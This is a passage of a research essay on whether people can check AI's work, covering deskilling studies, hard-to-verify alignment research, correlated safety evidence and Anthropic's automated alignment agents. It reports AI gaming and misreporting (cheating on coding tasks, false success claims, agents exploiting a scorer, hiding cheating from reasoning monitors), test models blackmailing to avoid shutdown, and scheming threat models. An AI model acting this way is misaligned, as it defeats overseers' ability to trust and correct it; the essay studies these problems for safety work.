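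The classic evidence for this is a 1999 study by Kruger and Dunning. According to *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026), students in the bottom quarter placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, about 50 points too high. The usual explanation is that they lacked both the skill and the ability to see that they lacked it. Some psychologists think much of the pattern is a statistical artefact, because anyone who scores very low and guesses that they are near the average will appear overconfident. Fernandes and colleagues cite larger studies that found the same pattern, including one that used the same logic problems.

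In their own experiments, a statistical model showed the pattern among people without AI but not among those with it. Most people with AI scored about as well as the AI, so their scores were no longer a good measure of what they knew. The missing pattern therefore doesn't mean that AI makes less skilled people better judges of its answers. A proper test would have to measure each person's knowledge separately.

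AI may also make it harder for people to notice when they should check. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that instant, fluent answers reduce the signs of difficulty that normally prompt people to check, especially among novices. A researcher who struggles with a textbook for a week is likely to discover that her problem is harder than it looked, but she may never discover this if AI gives her a clean result in three minutes.

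The more ordinary explanation for accepting bad output is that people are saving time. They know the answer may be wrong and could check it, but don't think checking is worth the trouble. The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| | Knowingly saving time | Unaware of being unable to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in an unchecked answer | Modest | High |
| Higher pay for accuracy | Catches many more errors | Catches few more errors |
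| Learning that the answer contains an error | Finds it, given time | Still cannot find it |
| Cheap access to a specialist | Uses it when the stakes are high | Sees little need for it |

The existing experiments suggest that both explanations are partly right. In the film experiments, paying people made them ask the AI less often, from 5.3 to 4.5 times in six questions, and raised their accuracy, so some of the unpaid participants' errors came from not trying very hard. But most of the AI's effect remained, and paid participants were still highly confident. The payments were tiny, and larger ones might have done more. Shaw and Nave got a bigger improvement, but they combined payment with feedback, so it is impossible to say which mattered more. The payment gave people a reason to check, and the feedback showed them that the AI made mistakes.

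None of these experiments compared the same people in familiar and unfamiliar fields. A new experiment could test each person in both, showing her a series of AI outputs, some of them wrong, and asking how likely she would be to notice an error in each. It could then tell her which outputs contained errors and give her plenty of time and a generous reward for finding them. If she found nearly all of them in both fields, she had accepted wrong outputs earlier mostly to save time. If she found very few in the unfamiliar field after expecting to do well there, she hadn't known that she couldn't judge those outputs.

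## Does working with AI in a new field teach you enough to check it?

In most experiments, people learn less from a task when AI helps them with it, probably because they skip the parts that would have taught them most. People who use AI in an unfamiliar field may therefore remain unable to check its work. Those who use AI to understand the task seem to learn about as much as people who work without it, but this may be partly because better learners choose to use it that way.

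### Learning a new programming library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the trial closest to this case. The participants were 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, describes them as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. All could search the web, and half also had a GPT-4o chatbot that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI, which covered debugging, reading code and understanding concepts.

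People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average (roughly 23 minutes compared with 25), a difference that could be due to chance. The average hides some of the benefit, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everybody with AI finished it. On the quiz, people with AI averaged 50% and those without it 67%. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is nearer 15 percentage points than 17.)

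The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the code-reading ones, though Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown and show it only in a chart. Debugging means finding out where code is wrong and why, so it is the part of the quiz closest to checking an AI's work. People without AI had practised it more, running into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI. Some of these errors, such as calling a function without the keyword that makes it run, exposed misunderstandings of Trio itself, and the quiz covered the same ideas.

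The blogger jenniferplusplus, in *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, objects that the group without AI also seems to have lacked ordinary tools such as code completion, and that a timed quiz right after the task is a poor measure of learning. Lacking those tools could have hurt or helped that group's learning, because poor tools make a session more stressful but may also force people to learn details they would normally skip.

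A later experiment partly answers the second objection. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI with 26 who did not, and tested their memory of the work twice. The students without AI spent longer on the work (24 minutes versus 16) and scored higher both times. By the second test, 41% of those who had used AI could not recall a single line of the code, compared with 4% of the others. Remembering code is different from being able to find bugs in it, but the quiz results also favored the students without AI.

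The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less from each task with AI, but argues that they may still learn more overall because they do more tasks. To use his example, someone who learns 75% as much from each task has to complete a third more tasks to learn the same amount. The average time saved in the trial would allow only about 9% more. Goedecke points out that half of the AI users spent time retyping the chatbot's code by hand, and that GPT-4o was already an old model. A current agent would save far more time, but it would also leave the person with less to do, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chatbots do. The noughts-and-crosses experiment described earlier suggests they are right, because students with an agent understood their own code much less well than students with a limited chatbot.

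The trial compares using AI with doing the same work by hand, but without AI, many people would never have used the library. None of the participants had used Trio before, so the AI group probably learned something about it. A person can therefore know more about a field after working in it with AI and still know too little to check what she produced.

### Students with a chatbot and a tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known earlier experiment, which took place at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Nearly a thousand students worked on practice problems in mathematics with one of three kinds of help. Some had only their notes and textbook, some had GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot, and some had a tutoring version that had the correct solutions and instructions to give hints instead of answers. All of them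 then took an exam on similar problems without help. The table adds the estimated effect of each chatbot to the average grade of students without AI, using figures from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Tutoring version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam without AI | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

The ordinary chatbot gave the right answer about half the time. Its arithmetic mistakes lowered students' practice grades about as much as its reasoning mistakes did, although the students knew enough arithmetic to catch many of the arithmetic mistakes. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the students were copying its answers. Students who used the chatbot did worse on the exam but did not think they had learned less. Those who used the tutor wrongly believed it had improved their exam performance.

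More recent models can have the same effect in a much shorter time. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had adults solve fraction problems. Some of the adults could use GPT-5, which had the correct answers, until the researchers took it away without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems and the others solved 74%. But that experiment excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people who were bad at fractions could avoid exclusion by copying from the AI. A second experiment based exclusions on a test taken beforehand, and the scores were 71% for people who had used AI and 77% for the others. The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect, but a 6-point loss after a quarter of an hour is still worrying.

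There is less evidence about lasting effects. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a subject, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 points lower than those who had studied traditionally. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites another experiment, which detected no lasting harm or benefit, and treats lasting skill loss as unproven.

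### Can experts lose the ability to check?

Experts already have the skills that beginners need, but they may lose them if AI does the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic version of this argument about operators of automated industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An operator who no longer runs the process by hand gets out of practice, yet she has to take over when the automation fails, in the unusual situations that demand the most skill. The more reliable the system is, the less practice she gets. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training. She also warned that later generations of supervisors would not have learned by running plants manually, as the first generation had.

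Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that may show this happening in medicine. It followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres before and after they began using AI to find growths in the bowel. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before they began using AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI in the three months after. Here the skill and the ability to check the AI are nearly the same, because a doctor who finds fewer growths on her own will presumably also find fewer of those the AI misses.

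The study was observational and did not randomize which patients were examined with AI. The patients or other things about the clinics may have changed between the two periods. For example, if doctors tended to use AI for patients more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had AI and in 27.2% after they lost it. This trial was not randomised either. Its confidence intervals rule out a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. Detection of polyps of that size is also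 a slightly different measure from detection of adenomas.

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI altogether. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to get out of practice.

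The seven less experienced Norwegian endoscopists benefited while they had AI, finding polyps in 39.5% of colonoscopies, up from 31.9%. Once they stopped using it, the figure was 36.3%, but almost all of the apparent improvement over 31.9% disappeared when the researchers accounted for who performed each colonoscopy. So having AI point out polyps in about 90 colonoscopies each did not detectably teach them to find more on their own. Some of them performed few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest gain.

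### The paradox of supervision

Anthropic's staff study describes the same problem in software and calls it the "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by using it. One employee worried less about losing the ability to code independently than about losing the ability to use AI safely. Another said that people who hunt for a bug by hand read a lot of unrelated code and documentation and so learn how the system works, which they miss out on when Claude takes them straight to the bug. That knowledge may be what later lets them notice an error they aren't looking for.

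Some of their colleagues were less worried. One admitted to losing skills but said they "could come back if they ever needed to". The Norwegian results are compatible with that. But people have to notice that something is wrong before they know they need the skill, and they may have lost some of their ability to notice. The reassurance also doesn't apply to people who never had the skill. A senior engineer said that learning "the hard way" had taught them what a good answer should look like, and that a beginner would now need deliberate effort to learn the same thing.

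Another employee said that exploring and testing ideas more quickly had accelerated their learning in some areas. This is the better reply because it also applies to newcomers. Someone who can try ten designs in a day instead of one sees more of them fail and can learn from that, but only where failure is easy to see.

Others compared AI to the programming languages that freed programmers from managing a computer's memory by hand. Most programmers now do good work without understanding memory in any depth. They can do this because the software that manages it rarely fails, but AI is not yet that reliable on difficult work. Some engineers at Anthropic occasionally do a task without Claude, even when they know Claude would succeed, to maintain their skills.

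### Asking for explanations or asking for answers

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the Trio trial and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
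| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI, and took no longer. The 12 in the last three rows averaged 33%. Effort alone doesn't explain the difference, since people who typed out the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it.

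The last row is the most troubling for verification. These four people asked AI to find the errors, as somebody who can't find them herself naturally would, and they learned the least and took the longest. They may have been struggling anyway, and four people are too few to tell.

People chose how to use the AI, so the table can't show that asking for explanations caused the higher scores. In the second fractions experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the group without AI. But people who had AI and reported not using it solved 89%. They had worked under much the same conditions as the group without AI, so they were probably abler or more motivated from the start, even though they hadn't stood out on a short test beforehand. Such differences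 may also explain part of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers. The same doubt applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who put more independent effort into logic puzzles improved more. The number of times they asked for help made no difference once the researchers had accounted for effort and initial ability.

The Turkish experiment is better evidence, because the researchers decided which classes got which version. Unlike the chatbot, the tutor withheld answers and had the correct solutions. But the chatbot's reasoning mistakes did not measurably carry over to the exam, so withholding answers probably made most of the difference.

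A person who wants to check AI's work in a new field should probably attempt the problem first, ask AI for hints and explanations, and try to find her own errors before asking AI to look for them. She learns much less if she asks for a finished answer or has AI do the debugging. Even with the better habits, people mostly learned about as much as they would have without AI, and not clearly more.

They also depend on errors that people can see. The programmers learning Trio got a warning or a crash when they misunderstood something, but the alignment researcher whose AI treats 400 grouped runs as independent gets neither. She could ask the AI to explain every step, understand the explanation, and still not realize that the method is wrong.

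## Which parts of alignment research are hardest to check?

The hardest parts of alignment research to check are judgements about what test results imply for more capable AI systems, and about how much a large body of such results proves. Unlike the questions in the experiments described so far, these judgements have no known right answer to check against, so finding a better expert helps only up to a point.

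### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, using terms from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. A *crisp task*, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria, so experts reliably agree on whether the result is right. A *fuzzy task*, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

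Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check because people's judgement of them isn't systematically flawed. It is hard to define what a bus looks like, but people easily recognise one in a picture. People can also tell whether a paragraph reads well, which is why companies can use human feedback to train models to write.

Asking more reviewers would help if they made mistakes at random. If each reviewer independently has a 70% chance of judging a paper correctly, a majority of 15 will be right about 95% of the time. But adding reviewers makes a wrong verdict more likely when the paper contains a mistake that each of them will probably overlook. If that probability is 70%, the majority will overlook the mistake about 95% of the time.

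Many tasks that look crisp contain fuzzy ones. An AI agent that tests a model for bad behaviour may report a single number, but it first has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and whether an ambiguous response counts. The alignment researcher's figure of 48% depended on similar judgements, such as whether her 20 scenarios resemble those in which an agent that breaks rules would do real harm.

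### Sorting alignment research by how people check it

Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. The examples in the first two rows of this table come from current alignment work.

| Kind of work | Example | How people check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising a number | Making a model refuse more attempts to trick it into breaking its rules | Run the benchmark again | Whether the benchmark measures the real danger |
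| Ordinary empirical science | Finding out whether training a model on insecure code makes it behave badly elsewhere | Repeat and vary the experiment, and test new predictions | Whether the result holds for more capable models |
| Conceptual work | Deciding what evidence would show that a model is safe to release | Think and argue about it | Nearly everything |

Research tasks are easiest to hand over to AI when progress is measured by a number, because anyone can see whether the number went up. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose such tasks for their AI agents so that fixes would be judged by benchmark scores rather than by fallible people. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) lists other suitable tasks, including auditing games, but also problems that are hard to reduce to a number, such as whether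 a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about empirical alignment research. He attributes the success of sciences like physics and biology mainly to experiments and formal methods such as mathematics. Fields with less access to experiments have a harder time. Neuroscientists can't intervene freely in human brains, for example, and economists can rarely run controlled experiments. By this standard alignment researchers are well placed, because they can rerun a model as often as they like, alter its internal workings and see the results at computer speed.

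Conceptual work has neither kind of check when people need to evaluate it. Philosophy and long-range forecasting are typical examples, and experts in both disagree persistently. Carlsmith's examples from alignment include early proposals for supervising AI through debate, attempts to define agency formally, and constructing overall safety arguments.

Carlsmith defines conceptual work by how people can check it, not by how much original thought it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual work in this sense because other physicists could test its predictions. A question can also stop being conceptual. For example, researchers could only theorise about deceptive AI until models became capable enough for experiments. But a company may have to act on some answers before anybody can test them.

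In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) instead divides the field into empirical research, conceptual research and *direct alignment work*, the engineering that makes a particular system more aligned. He counts designing benchmarks and metrics as conceptual research, although empirical researchers usually do it and it is often the hardest part of their job. An agent that can run any experiment may still be unable to tell whether a metric captures what people care about.

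This matters more as agents get better at optimising metrics. Cotton-Barratt warns that developers may know more about how to train an aligned system than about how to measure alignment. In that case, optimising the best available metric could produce a worse system than following their best guess about training. Carlsmith cites a similar result from an experiment in which researchers trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it, so anyone counting the bad intentions in its reasoning would have recorded an improvement.

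Formal proof doesn't remove the difficulty either. A computer can check a proof that a system never deceives anyone under some mathematical definition of deception, but people still have to decide whether the definition is right. David Africa thinks AI can suggest such definitions but can't yet replace human judgement about whether they capture the right concern.

The same task can look easy or hard to check, depending on which part of it people have in mind. Scalable oversight is the study of methods that help a weaker judge evaluate a stronger AI's work. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* lists it among the areas where researchers can already measure progress, while Chen and colleagues give it as an example of a task that is hard to supervise.

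Leike has in mind a metric called *performance gap recovered*. Suppose a weak supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, and a strong model trained on the correct answers gets 90%. If the strong model gets 80% when trained only on the weak supervisor's answers, it has recovered two-thirds of the gap. Researchers need the correct answers to calculate this, so they can use the metric only on questions they can already grade. Raising it is a crisp task, but it is hard to supervise the work of deciding whether a method that raises it will also work on questions nobody can grade.

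Some people are now trying to check the metrics themselves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI assessing how well its internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The assessment could expose tests that miss known kinds of deception in current models, but it is less likely to reveal whether the tests would catch a kind that nobody has thought of.

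### A confident but wrong safety assessment

In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI agents helps people work out how to align the next. This work produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agents are *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys them, and they help assess their successors. At first, people choose the research directions and weigh the evidence. Later, agents propose directions, invent metrics and increasingly write the assessments, while people act more like a funding body that reviews the results of a grant.

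Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could fail even if the agents have no hidden goals, because their research could convince a company that it has aligned the next generation when it hasn't. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. The agents could sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next generation. In the second case, the company would at least know that it has a problem.

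They argue that if people train agents by rewarding research that looks right, the agents learn to avoid the errors that people notice, and the remaining errors will mostly be ones that people miss.

Suppose 10 of every 100 papers by AI agents contain an obvious error and another 10 contain a subtle one, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. A company then trains the agents on the reviewers' verdicts, which eliminates nine of the obvious errors and one of the subtle ones.

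| Per 100 papers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with an error | 20 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 10 | 1.8 |
| Errors missed | 10 | 8.2 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 18% |

In this invented case, the reviewers find 82% fewer errors after training but miss only 18% fewer. Training has improved the research, though by much less than the reviewers would conclude from their records. It would have made the research worse if the agents had learned to disguise their obvious errors. If all nine had become subtle, the reviewers would have missed about 16 errors instead of ten.

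Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer could easily correct this but might never think to look for it. Models can also pick up subtle clues about who wrote a text, so a test may reveal its purpose in ways that a human reviewer wouldn't know how to check.

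Volume also makes checking harder, because agents can write far more papers than people can read carefully, and reviewers in a hurry miss more. If one agent designs a metric that other agents optimise, an overlooked flaw in it will affect all of their work. Methods for aligning AI systems far more capable than people may depend on concepts that people can't follow, in which case human reviewers could not find the errors however long they spent looking.

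Some evidence suggests that AI agents misrepresent their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Those models date from April 2026, and the tasks were designed to elicit this behaviour. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar behaviour in everyday use, such as overselling results and leaving out problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. But people caught these errors, so they are only indirect evidence about the errors people miss.

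Bowkis et al. accept that human alignment researchers also make mistakes that their colleagues overlook. They argue that AI errors will probably be harder to find, which is plausible, but the paper doesn't compare how many errors remain in human and AI research after the same review.

Carlsmith considers the related objection that if people could solve alignment without AI, they must be able to recognise a solution, including one written by an AI. He answers that reviewers also rely on what they know about how the research was produced. They usually have good reason to believe that a colleague was honestly trying to get the right answer, but they have less evidence of this about an AI. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing human work is any good, so perhaps people wouldn't reliably recognise a human solution either.

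### Learning from failure

Science has often progressed even though scientists were poor judges of new ideas, so perhaps alignment research can also recover from its mistakes. In the 19th century, most physicists believed, with little evidence, that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. They abandoned this idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

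But correction works less well where hypotheses are hard to test, as in psychology. It was also safe for physicists to be wrong for decades while they gathered evidence, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that alignment researchers can't safely wait for a deployed system to expose their errors.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes the problem of checking alignment research as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Testing a drug on cells in a dish is safe but may reveal little about how it affects patients, while giving it to patients is informative but may kill them. The trade-off is easier for research that makes AI more capable. A company can have an agent trade with pretend money, then with real money, and eventually judge it by the value of a whole business. Failing even the last test might cost the company a lot of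 money but still leave it able to try again.

The most direct way to test an alignment method for *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people, would be to build one with the method and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Researchers have to use safer substitutes, such as experiments on weaker models or the opinions of human reviewers, and they can't be sure how well these predict how a superintelligence would behave.

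However, companies get useful feedback from the failures of current models. Several models released in 2025 blackmailed people in tests to avoid being shut down. Leike reports that such behaviour fell to essentially zero in Anthropic's Claude models, starting with Sonnet 4.5, after the company added training data aimed at it. He still calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models produce.

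Whether such lessons carry over depends partly on how quickly AI improves from one generation to the next. One commenter on Griffin's note is reassured that progress has been fast but fairly continuous. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, failures in one are a reasonable guide to the next. But companies would have to get many such steps right, and a model's behaviour might change suddenly even if its abilities improve gradually. For example, it might begin to hide a goal only once it was capable enough to succeed.

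Carlsmith offers another reason for hope. Companies also need to check AI's work in biology, product design and AI development, so they have strong commercial reasons to invent better ways of checking. He doubts that this is enough, because those methods might arrive too late, or only after companies have built much more dangerous systems. A method good enough for product design may also be too unreliable for irreversible decisions.

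### Ten favourable papers

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound given its assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each with some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of AI behaviour, for example that training selects a human-like character for the model to play. If that theory is wrong, all ten could mislead in the same direction.

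This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect. Suppose a company thinks the new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before it reads the ten papers, all of which turn out to be favourable. Each paper is certain to be favourable if the model is safe, and has a 50% chance of being favourable if the model is unsafe.

Let *p* be the probability that an unsafe model would get ten favourable papers. Since a safe model certainly would, and the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the remaining risk that the model is unsafe is

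*p* / (1 + *p*).

If the papers are independent, *p* is 0.5 multiplied by itself ten times, or 1 in 1,024. The remaining risk is about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten papers rest on one assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, every paper comes out favourable whether the model is safe or not. Then

*p* = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.201,

and the remaining risk is about 17%. A company that treated the papers as independent would underestimate the danger by a factor of more than 170, although it had read every paper correctly.

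More favourable papers that rest on the same assumption hardly reduce the risk. An eleventh leaves it at 17%, while a favourable paper that doesn't rest on the assumption cuts it to 9%. If the original ten had been split equally between two unrelated assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being false, the risk would have been about 5%. With a single shared assumption, the company would need to be more than 99% sure it was true to get the risk below 1%.

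The run of good results is also a reason to doubt the assumption. Ten favourable papers are certain if the assumption is false, but if it is true they require a safe model or a lot of luck. The results therefore raise the probability that the assumption is false from 20% to 33%.

Sensible readers who know that AI research often contains errors will give it less weight, but whether this protects them depends on how they discount it. Suppose a cautious reader assumes that an unsafe model would get a favourable paper 80% of the time instead of 50%, but still treats the papers as independent. The table compares her estimate of the risk with the correct one.

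| Favourable papers | Treated as independent | Independent, but each discounted | Correct, with a shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 44% | 38% |
| 5 | 3% | 25% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1% | 17% |

The cautious reader, who discounts each paper, is too pessimistic at first, but after 20 papers her estimate of the risk is far too low. AI agents can produce papers in large numbers, so discounting each one only delays the mistake. Because the papers could all be wrong together, she would need to limit how much the whole body of work can reassure her. That limit makes a disaster less likely, but it also means that thousands of extra papers may reassure her little more than the first few did.

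People may find such restraint difficult. The students in the flight simulator knew their computer aid could fail, but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

In practice, nobody would know the 20% figure, and many assumptions would overlap. AI agents may share errors because they have the same weights, training data and methods. Human reviewers may share blind spots, and both groups may take the same ideas for granted. Models from different companies would probably share fewer of these errors, but they learn from much of the same text, and the same research community influences how people use them.

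An assumption that many papers share can also suddenly stop being true. For example, many studies might reasonably assume that a model can't interfere with its own training. If a new model learned to do so, all of those studies would become unreliable at once.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and from safety engineering, where analysts draw networks of how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These methods would help with assumptions that people have noticed. A company could also base its decision on a few key papers, which would leave it fewer connections to understand. But if an AI agent chose the papers, the company would have to trust the agent's judgement about which ones mattered. Bowkis and colleagues think that current methods for helping people oversee AI don't solve the problem of combining connected evidence.

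### Plausible but worthless research

Wentworth (2025) made a similar argument more than a year earlier in *The Case Against AI Control Research*. He argues that the most likely route to disaster is "slop", research that looks fine at first glance but doesn't solve the problem. In his scenario, a company builds the first AI that can greatly speed up research and asks it how to align superintelligence. The AI produces a plausible answer. The alignment team can't test the answer safely and has little experience with such systems, so it accepts the answer, and the company goes ahead.

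Wentworth thinks obvious precautions could fail for the same reason. The team might ask the AI to criticise its own proposal, but an argument that satisfies the team is easier to find than a real solution, so the AI will probably find such an argument first. Establishing that the AI isn't scheming would rule out deliberate sabotage, but its answer could still be wrong.

He mainly criticized research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they try to. Buck Shlegeris, one of its leading proponents, replied that preventing sabotage by scheming AI still deserves a substantial share of safety research. The two disagree about priorities, but Shlegeris also wants more work on getting useful research from AI that isn't scheming.

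Another commenter objected that the failures on Wentworth's list would undermine any programme of safety research, saying that some were failures of leadership, such as a company never asking its alignment team for help, and the rest were cases of researchers fooling themselves. Wentworth answered that good technical understanding makes both less likely, because managers and average researchers can act sensibly more easily in a field that somebody understands well. The objection is a fair reply to his case against control research in particular, but it doesn't make plausible wrong answers easier to detect.

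A different reply is that AI could help by producing convincing evidence of danger, which might persuade companies to slow down. Carlsmith counts this among the benefits of automated alignment research. Such evidence should be easier to check than evidence of safety. If a model sabotages an experiment, other researchers can repeat the experiment to confirm it, whereas no number of clean results can rule out every danger. Competition might still lead companies to ignore the warning.

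Leike answers that people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. That AI can then work on aligning superintelligence, so people don't have to check a solution to that harder problem. He expects people to be able to read and understand its work, since it would be in their own field. This makes the task much easier than the one Wentworth describes. But understanding a paper isn't always enough to judge it, as the disagreements among human alignment researchers show.

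Leike admits that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite focusing much of its oversight research on them, and that it doesn't really know why. He suggests workarounds such as training models on examples of good research judgement, or letting them try many ideas and then repeating the most interesting results many times. Repetition would catch flukes and careless mistakes, but not a false assumption shared by every repetition, as in the ten papers.

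He also points out that such judgements take up only a very small part of alignment researchers' time, so automating everything else would still let them do far more. That is a strong argument for using AI on the crisp tasks, but it is less reassuring about the final safety assessment. The value of all the other work can depend on a judgement that takes little time, such as which assumption to build on.

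## What have automated alignment researchers achieved, and how was their work checked?

In two experiments in 2026, Anthropic had AI agents do alignment research by themselves, proposing ideas, testing them and deciding what to try next. Both times, the agents' best methods scored higher than those of the human researchers in the comparison. A computer scored every attempt, so nobody had to judge each idea. People still had to make sure that a higher score meant real progress, which was harder than they had expected. Anthropic makes the agents, so it has an interest in good results, but it has published the code for both experiments.

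### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem in scalable oversight called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak AI model labels examples, and a strong model learns from those labels, mistakes included. The aim is for the strong model to perform much better than the weak one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future AI system whose work they can't fully judge.

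In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The score was performance gap recovered (PGR), the metric Leike has in mind when he calls scalable oversight measurable. A PGR of 0 means the strong model is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on the correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work. This doesn't show that an agent does better research per hour than a person, because two people can't work more than 336 hours in a week, and these two kept to existing methods while the agents could try anything. The agents' work cost about $18,000, including computing. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in its later experiment, 800 hours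 of human work would have cost $120,000 in pay alone.

People contributed to the agents' success by giving each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score. More detailed guidance made the results worse. When the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents stopped running the quick preliminary tests they had used to decide which ideas to pursue.

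The PGR of 0.97 probably overstates how good the best method is. The agents never saw the test answers, but they could submit as often as they liked and see each score, so they could keep whatever happened to suit that test. The method's results on new subjects, where the researchers adjusted its settings but not its design, are a better guide. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives a PGR of 0.94 for judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 for judging computer code, the latter still double the human baseline. Another of the agents' methods scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code.

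The researchers also tried one method, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task, on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. This is a reason not to assume that such methods work on production models, but it doesn't prove that they fail, because the researchers tested only one method and suspect that they measured the model's own preferences too crudely.

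### Raising the score without solving the problem

The agents also found ways to score well that had nothing to do with weak-to-strong supervision. They exploited patterns in the data that revealed the answers, kept the luckiest of many random runs, extracted correct answers from the scoring system, and worked out answers in ways that bypassed both models. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this. When they blocked some of these tricks, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught using such tricks.

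Researchers usually test whether a result is real by trying the method on different data. On the maths and coding tasks, methods that exploited patterns in the data passed this test, presumably because the new data contained the same patterns. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have accepted these methods, so Anthropic recommends that people inspect the agents' methods as well as their results.

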